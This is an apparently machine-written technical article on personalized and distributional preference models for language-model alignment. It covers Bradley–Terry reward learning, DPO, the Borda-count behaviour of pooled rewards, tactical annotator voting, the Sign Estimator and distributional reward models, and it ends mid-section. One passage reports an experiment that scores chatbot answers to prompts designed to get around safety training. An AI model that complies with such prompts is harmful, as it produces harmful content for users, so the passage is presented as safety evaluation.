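# Personalized and distributional preference models for AI systems

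## Learning a reward from many people's comparisons

Personalized and distributional preference models fit AI systems, mostly language models, to human judgments while accounting for differences among the people judging. A personalized model scores or writes answers differently for different users, while a distributional model represents how much people's judgments vary. Both differ from a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer pools judgments from many people and fits a single scoring function to them.

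RLHF involves two models. The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score for how good the response is. The reward model learns from people's judgments, and the policy then learns from the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters in this kind of work mostly look at two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, which is often easier than writing a good answer themselves. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. To train it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

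The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models fitted to their answers predicted those same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors left out of the fitting with 69.6%. A single score therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have, but it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of these errors are due to noise, and some presumably reflect persistent disagreement, which would remain if each person answered again. One answer per person per question isn't enough to tell the two apart. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already encountered significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. The InstructGPT contractors had also passed a screening test, so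 their agreement rate can't be taken as the public's. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the gap between their rewards:

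$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a coin flip. A gap of 1 means the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, because only the gaps enter the formula. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimizing

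$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. The reward model is typically a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

Neither formula has a symbol for who is judging, so one reward function represents the interests of the whole population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The model also makes the strong assumption that preferences are never circular, since no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's choices can form such a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons.

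Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown, which limits what a developer can learn from their comparisons, whatever formula the developer fits. If both responses are long, the label carries no information about who would have liked a short one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) connects this limit to decades of research on opinion polling, where the options offered can strongly affect what a survey appears to show about a population.

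### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, the developer adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher, while holding it near a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

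The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it grows when the policy favors text that the reference model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Developers pay that price for two reasons. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it saw in training, and without the penalty the best policy on paper puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. The objective has an exact solution:

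$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the trained policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down by its reward. When $\beta$ is large, the policy barely differs from the reference model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method known as DPO. It inverts this solution to write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels out of the Bradley–Terry gap. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons using the same kind of logistic loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still pools the comparisons, so everything below about a single reward applies to it too.

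Much of today's training uses neither human comparisons nor the KL penalty. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, developers use that check instead of a reward model. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that the recipes for tool-using models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have dropped the KL penalty, and that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. But no program can check whether a particular reader wanted a shorter answer, so developers still depend on reward models for matters of taste.

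Personalization also raises a question of cost, since retraining every weight of a large model for each user is out of the question. The usual way round it is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction, so that the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, the original has about 151 million entries. With an inner dimension (the rank) of 4, the correction has about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which puts a hundred adapted versions at about 354 gigabytes in place of 35 terabytes. Later experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full retraining on small and medium datasets, and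 in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but falls behind once the data exceed what the correction can hold. One server can also keep many such corrections in memory and answer different users with different ones.

Training a model for each person is hard because labels are scarce, not because of storage. Users in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on their own conversations with language models, have 5.7 conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026).

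### Two users, one reward

Suppose Ana likes long answers and Ben likes short ones, equally strongly. For Ana the long answer is worth 2 points more than the short one, and for Ben it is worth 2 points less. Under Bradley–Terry, Ana picks the long answer 88% of the time and Ben picks it 12% of the time. Each supplies the same number of labels. In the pool, the long answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, and the only reward gap that predicts one half is

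$$r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}) = 0$$

The fitted reward model predicts either user's choices no better than a coin flip, with an average loss of 0.69. A separate reward model for each user would reach 0.37. Two users who didn't care about length would have produced the same pool of labels.

Because the shared reward difference between long and short answers is zero, training doesn't change how often the policy writes long ones. If the reference model writes them 70% of the time, the trained policy does too, for both Ana and Ben. With separate rewards and $\beta = 1$, Ana would get long answers 95% of the time and Ben 24%. Lee and colleagues make the same argument with formal and casual responses. The shared reward is about equal for the two styles, and neither user gets what they asked for.

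The same problem arises when the two groups are unequal. With three Anas for every Ben, the long answer wins 69% of the pooled comparisons, the fitted gap is 0.8, and Ben now gets long answers 84% of the time. If we add a very long answer, which Ana likes 2 points more than the long one and Ben likes 2 points less, it also beats the long answer 69% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that fits both results must predict that the very long answer beats the short one 83% of the time, but in the pool it wins only 74% of the time, so no single set of scores fits all three win rates. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. Whether Ana or Ben is asking is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. In such cases, the pooled reward ranks responses by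 their Borda count, an average win rate.

### Where to keep the disagreement

A developer who does not want to lose Ana and Ben in the average has several places to put the difference between them.

The reward model can output a spread of scores in place of one number. A long answer would then get a wide spread and an answer that everyone finds passable a narrow one. Such a distributional reward model can warn that people disagree about a response. It does not indicate which of them is typing. (Nor can it get the spread from anonymous votes on a single pair, as the indifferent users above make plain. It needs comparisons with other responses, or ratings.)

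Another option is to assume that users fall into types and infer each user's type from a few of their answers. The reward becomes $r(x, y, z)$, where $z$ is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity representing the user's type or tastes. Two or three comparisons might be enough to place Ben among the people who like short answers. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to any real community or stable set of values.

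Fitting each user separately avoids types, and a common way to make it affordable is to share most of the work. The reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u^{\top}\boldsymbol{\phi}(x,y)$$

where the reward features $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ are a few scoring functions common to everyone and the user weights $\mathbf{w}_u$ are that person's own. If one feature scores thoroughness and another brevity, Ana's weights might be 0.9 and 0.1 and Ben's the reverse. Only those few numbers have to come from Ben's own data.

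All of these change the reward. A developer can instead leave every parameter unchanged and put Ben's profile, his past conversations or examples of answers he liked into the prompt. This approach, called in-context personalization, requires the smallest change, but it depends on the model using that information properly.

Finally, Ben or the company that runs the service can set the trade-off between thoroughness and brevity by hand. Developers can train the system on several objectives so that it follows this setting, or the system can apply the setting when it generates a response, through best-of-N selection or reward-guided decoding. Nobody has to infer anything about Ben, but a setting must already exist for the thing he cares about.

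### Three senses of pluralism

These techniques serve different aims, and "respecting people's differences" is too vague to test. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and most of the field now uses its vocabulary. A policy question shows the distinctions better than Ana and Ben's disagreement, which is only over style. Wu and Bodhwani use the question of whether the city should expand its car-free streets.

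An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, such as expanding access broadly, expanding it with exemptions, and keeping it as it is. The name comes from the Overton window, the set of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model suits advice on questions with no settled answer, but somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

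A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow from that priority. Developers must choose which perspectives to allow. A broad label, such as a nationality, can bring out a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the answer under a label proves little unless the answer moves toward what the people in question think.

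A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers should fall in the same proportions. This is useful for researchers piloting a survey or simulating a public, but it works poorly for questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be able to describe a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

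In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that standard training worked against the distributional kind. They compared models' answers with people's survey answers before and after alignment training, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance to US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance also rose for nearly every other model they tried.

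Personalization fits this scheme awkwardly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related aim, because predicting one person well is no evidence that a system represents a population's disagreements. Keeping the two separate is safer when judging evidence, because a system that matches a population overall can still mispredict the people in it. In their illustration, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps these probabilities when it imitates each group. Its overall answers split evenly, as the population's do, so it scores a perfect match despite being badly wrong about both groups.

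## What one reward learns when the reasons for disagreement are hidden

Ana and Ben disagree about length, and a pooled reward model cannot see which of them is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put this situation into a general form. They write $u(a,z)$ for the utility of a response, meaning how much it is worth to the person judging it. The reward model sees the response $a$ and its prompt, but not the hidden context $z$. If each person picks the response with the higher utility, then $a$ beats $b$ in the pooled data with probability

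$$p(a,b) = \Pr_{z}\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

where a tie counts as half a win.

The annotator's identity is only one kind of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Once a developer merges the two parts, the criterion becomes hidden context. A fact available to the rater but not to the model, such as the date, is also hidden context. Carelessness counts too if $z$ includes a random error the person makes in valuing each response.

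### Why the pooled reward follows an average win rate

In this notation, the Borda count of response $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, so $r(a) > r(b)$ if and only if $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$.

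Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose the developer samples all pairs equally often. At the minimum of the loss, nudging any one score up or down no longer helps, and setting that derivative to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ against the whole field, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. The left side rises with $r(a)$, and it is the same function for every response because they all face the same field. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score, whatever reasons people had for their choices.

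The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when rewards are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can rank response A below response B even though every annotator prefers A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's individual rankings. Once a response is at the top of someone's ranking, that person can't raise its Borda count any further, however much they would gain from it.

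### A large gain for a few people

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have no use for the information and lose 1 unit of utility by reading it, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average gain is

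$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$$

but only 20% of users prefer to see the information. The pooled reward for including it is therefore lower, by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the result is weaker but does not reverse. The majority then picks the answer that includes the information 27% of the time and the minority almost always picks it, so that answer wins 41.5% of the pooled comparisons. If the minority's gain were 1,000 units, the average gain would be about 199, and the answer would still win 41.5% of the time.

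In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) identify the weighting behind this for utilities that are linear in a set of features, with normally distributed differences between the paired responses. In this setting, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes, and people whose choices vary more get more weight. Someone who cares so much that they always choose the same way gets almost none.

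Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants. Average utility assumes that gains can be compared between people, and it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to such people could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant example, though, discounting strong preferences seems plainly wrong.

### When comparisons reveal average utility

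The pooled ranking sometimes matches average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, provided that small differences between deviations are possible. Ordinary random error can meet these conditions. Differences in taste usually don't, because they are larger for some responses than for others. For example, people disagree far more about the Pell Grant paragraph than about a greeting.

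Even the noise may be more systematic than the condition allows. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets systematically pushed judgments in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

It would be natural to blame the Pell Grant result on majority rule, since most users there prefer the worse option. But the pooled reward can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses:

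- The first is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest.
- The second is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, who are among those who get nothing from the first.
- The third is worth 2 to everyone.

The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the first response beats each of the others 60% of the time. But the second beats the third 90% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60 against the first's 0.57, and the pooled reward ranks it highest. The first response is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the faults that RLHF inherits from Borda.

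Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ordering by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses, $a$ and $b$, and two populations. Response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, $b$ wins half of its comparisons with $a$. A method given only the comparisons must therefore give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

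That proof assumes people choose without error. Shirali and colleagues show that the impossibility remains for any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry, even though a person who barely cares will then sometimes choose the other way. The Pell Grant numbers give an example. A population in which everybody loses 0.343 units from the information also picks it 41.5% of the time, so its pooled data look the same as those of the population that gains 1.2 on average.

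Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the average utility of the best available policy divided by that of the trained policy, for the worst possible population. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the difference in utility between two responses is multiplied by a number $\eta$ that sets how reliably people choose the one they prefer. At $\eta = 5$, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user gives a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\eta/2$, or 2.5 when $\eta = 5$.

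RLHF can do worse than the $\eta/2$ bound. Without a constraint keeping the policy near the reference model, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and with that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy without using scores, achieves the $\eta/2$ bound. These are worst-case results, so they do not measure how much a typical population loses.

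### Middling answers and the choice of alternatives

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium-length ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
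| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count. Against the long summary, it loses nearly every time with the first type of user but wins 73% of the time with each of the other two types. However strongly the first type prefers the long summary, the medium summary can lose at most one whole comparison, and the milder preferences of the other two types offset that loss.

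The margin is tiny, and its effect depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose the reference model writes each length a third of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the pooled reward raises the share of medium summaries only to 33.6%, whereas training on the average reward would cut it to 26.4%. Optimizing the same pooled reward harder, with $\beta = 0.01$, raises the share to 64%. The margin itself is larger when people choose more reliably. If every user always picked the summary they preferred, medium would be chosen over either other length in two thirds of comparisons.

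A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with and how often. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half of users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. It also narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons. But the first wins 57% of its comparisons with the third, while the second wins only 52%. If the third response makes up 2% of those sampled and the other two share the rest equally, the pooled reward favors the second response, but at 4% it favors the first. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help because the result already assumes an unlimited amount.

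This dependence is hard to avoid with language models because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

Shirali and colleagues took a real example from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers split respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way or declined to answer, and estimated each group's reward for every option from its answers. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was each group's second or third choice.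 The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", which was the Republicans' first choice and the unaligned group's second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

They picked that question to illustrate the problem, so a count across 1,519 Pew questions is more informative. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top choice in 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These are survey options with rewards estimated under a choice model, not chatbot responses, but they suggest that the effect extends beyond invented numbers, though it isn't universal.

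### Why an annotator might lie

Borda's rule is vulnerable to tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled reward learning inherits this weakness. Suppose 60% of annotators like a plain answer best, then a bulleted one, then one in rhyme. The other 40% put bullets first, plain second and rhyme last. If everyone is honest, the plain answer wins 80% of its comparisons with the other two and the bulleted answer wins 70%. Now suppose the minority claims to prefer rhyme, everyone's last choice, to plain. The plain answer drops to 60%, and the bulleted answer wins even though the majority prefers the plain one.

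Asking annotators for more than a ranking doesn't remove the temptation to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that estimate each annotator's reward separately and then combine the estimates. In the worst case, one annotator can ruin the resulting policy by faking a strong preference about a feature that no one cares about. They also prove that any method that never rewards lying can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable total utility, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The reason is a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed outcomes.

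Restricting the problem gives better results. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the annotators' estimated tastes, which makes lying nearly pointless under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face. They count only which side each person takes, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But a majority vote would drop the Pell Grant information again. A developer who wants to give weight to strong preferences has to accept that people will have some incentive to fake them.

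All of this concerns what would benefit annotators who care about the final model and know roughly how others will answer. It is not evidence that hired raters behave this way, and a contractor paid by the task has little reason to do so.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues respond to the impossibility theorem by asking what can be recovered if the population is reasonably well behaved. Their Sign Estimator keeps the anonymous comparisons and the single reward, and changes only the loss. With $Y = 1$ when the person picks $x_1$ and $Y = 0$ when they pick $x_2$, it minimizes

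$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)\big]$$

In the new loss, a comparison adds −1 if the reward model orders the pair as the person did and +1 if it doesn't, regardless of the gap between the two rewards. The usual logistic loss is fitted to how often each response wins, so a 90% win rate against a weak rival could push the second of the three responses above the first. The new loss depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair, so it would order those three correctly.

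For the majority to be a reliable guide, Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are symmetric around the average. For everyone who values a response 2 units above the average, there is somebody who values it 2 units below. The proof applies this symmetry to the gap between two responses. Write $t$ for the average gap and $\epsilon$ for a person's deviation from it. The chance that a random person picks the first response is

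$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\sigma(t+\epsilon)\big]$$

When $t = 0$, the deviations in one direction cancel those in the other, so $g(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Because $g$ rises with $t$, the first response wins more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher. Average utility therefore orders every pair as the majority does, and a reward that minimizes the loss must rank the responses the same way. Pooled Bradley–Terry learning can still get the order wrong under the same assumption.

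This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which every method fails for at least one population but may work for others. The two populations in the 2023 proof make a good test because both are symmetric (values of 3 and −1 lie equally far from their average of 1). The two results differ because people in the 2023 proof choose without error, so $b$ wins exactly half the time in both populations. With Bradley–Terry noise, $b$ wins 61% of the time in the first population and 39% in the second, and the majority is right in each. Shirali and colleagues' version of the theorem allows for noise, but it also covers asymmetric populations, which the symmetry assumption excludes.

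The Pell Grant population is lopsided, with most users slightly below the average and a few far above it. The information still wins only 41.5% of the time, so the Sign Estimator would drop it too, and it would also choose the medium summary. The estimator corrects errors that come from matching win rates, but it doesn't help when a majority outvotes a minority with stronger preferences.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model given a real person's survey answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied each persona's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Standard reward learning ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the population's average utility. The Sign Estimator did so for about 8%, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that tracked which persona gave each label and sorted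 the personas into groups. But the personas' choice probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, and real people may disagree more than the simulated ones did. The developer must also replace the sign function with a smooth approximation, because training needs a nonzero slope and the sign function's slope is zero almost everywhere.

Another way around the theorem is to collect more than the choice. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of labels from the same annotator helps, and the 2023 paper proposes a distributional reward model to flag where hidden context matters. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, keep annotators anonymous and record how long each choice takes. They use a standard model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold,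 so a stronger preference produces a faster choice. If everyone shares a threshold, their method recovers the average utility gap from one timed choice per person, without assuming symmetry. A student who picks the Pell Grant answer at once would then count for more than one who hesitates before picking the other answer.

The method worked on synthetic data and on an existing dataset of people's choices between sooner and later rewards, where learning from choices alone stayed biased however much data it had. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody can yet apply the method to them. Comparing two long chatbot answers also takes a lot of reading, and a developer would have to separate reading time from decision time.

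## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

Comparisons may show where hidden context matters even when they can't reveal average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to find where it matters. The method uses the usual anonymous comparisons to fit a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each response.

### Fitting a spread to comparisons

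In the mean-and-variance version, the network reads a response $a$ and outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$. The response's score is then a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. To predict a comparison between $a$ and $b$, the model draws a score for each, and the higher score wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the loss for a comparison that $a$ won is

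$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. If $\sigma$ were the same for every response, this would be nearly the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

A wide spread pulls a response's win rates toward one half. For example, suppose a response has mean 1 and its rivals all have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's standard deviation is also 0.5, it almost always beats a poor rival with mean −3 and almost never beats an excellent one with mean 3. If its standard deviation is 3, it beats the poor rival 91% of the time and the excellent one 26% of the time. The model can learn this pattern only if the response, or others like it, is compared with several rivals in training.

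The categorical version drops the normal curve. It fixes $n$ evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and outputs a probability for each one. In the 2023 experiments there were ten, running from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that $a$ gets the higher score, with ties counting half. This version can put half of the probability near 0 and half near 1, which suits a response that people either love or hate. A normal curve would peak in the middle, where nobody's opinion lies.

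Both versions draw the two scores independently, even though one person judges both responses. Suppose one of two long answers is better written. Ana scores both highly and Ben scores both low, but both prefer the better-written one. A model that draws each score separately from a wide spread will predict a more even split in preferences than actually occurs.

To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow a statistic from regression:

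$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the mean scores differ between responses, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]$ is the average variance around those means. If the numerator is 3 and the average variance is 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, meaning the visible text explains three quarters of the variation in scores and hidden context accounts for the rest.

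The spread differs from uncertainty due to limited data, which shrinks as more comparisons come in. Ana and Ben would still disagree about a long answer after a million comparisons, so its spread should stay wide. Conversely, a narrow spread for an unfamiliar kind of response does not mean the prediction is reliable.

### The 2023 experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem in which each response was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone valued responses below 0.8 at $a$. Responses of 0.8 or more were worth either $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability, so their average value was still $a$. Ordinary reward learning followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.90 for responses just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8. The distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the responses above 0.8.

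Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. At first, the reward models could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This made the criterion impossible to predict from the prompt, but it also meant the experiment tested a conflict they had built into the data.

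The method detected the conflict, as $r^2$ was lowest on the mixed data in both versions. For mean-and-variance models based on Llama-2-7B, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The corresponding values for the categorical models were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from the mixture in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, $r^2$ is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version. Part of the difference between versions may come from a term in the categorical loss that stabilized training by rewarding wider spreads.

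The researchers then took 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. In each pair, one chatbot had given a harmful answer and another a safe one. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and measured its accuracy on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness.

| Reward model | Favored the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
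|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

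Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by their mean predicted score. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution. Only 1% of the distribution lies below the 0.01 quantile, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution. If a harmful answer has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, its quantile score is −2.7, so it ranks below a refusal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which scores −0.2.

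The harmful answer won in 47 pairs with the single-score model and in 25 with the categorical model. That is a large reduction, but the test was small and covered only the scoring of existing answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these rewards. Risk-averse scoring is for cases where nobody recorded which criterion each rater used. A developer who has that information can do better by training a separate reward model for each criterion and combining them.

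Risk aversion also penalizes responses that should be chosen. The Pell Grant information is worth 1.2 units on average, but most users lose 1 unit when it is included. Its 0.01 quantile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the information out, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out. A normal curve with the same mean and variance has a 0.01 quantile of −9, which makes the information look far worse, even though no user loses more than 1 unit.

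### Disagreement among real annotators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the method on naturally occurring disagreements. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

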